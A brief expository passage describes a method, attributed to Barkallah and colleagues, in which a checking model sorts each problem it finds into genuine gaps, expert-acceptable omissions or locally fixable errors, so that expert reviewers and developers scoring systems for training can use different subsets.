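Developers can use different rules for different purposes. In Barkallah and colleagues' method, the checking model sorts each problem it finds into a genuine gap, an omission that an expert would accept, or an error that a small local correction would fix. A later stage determines which of these count. An expert with only an hour could read just the genuine gaps, while a developer scoring the system for training could use the full list.
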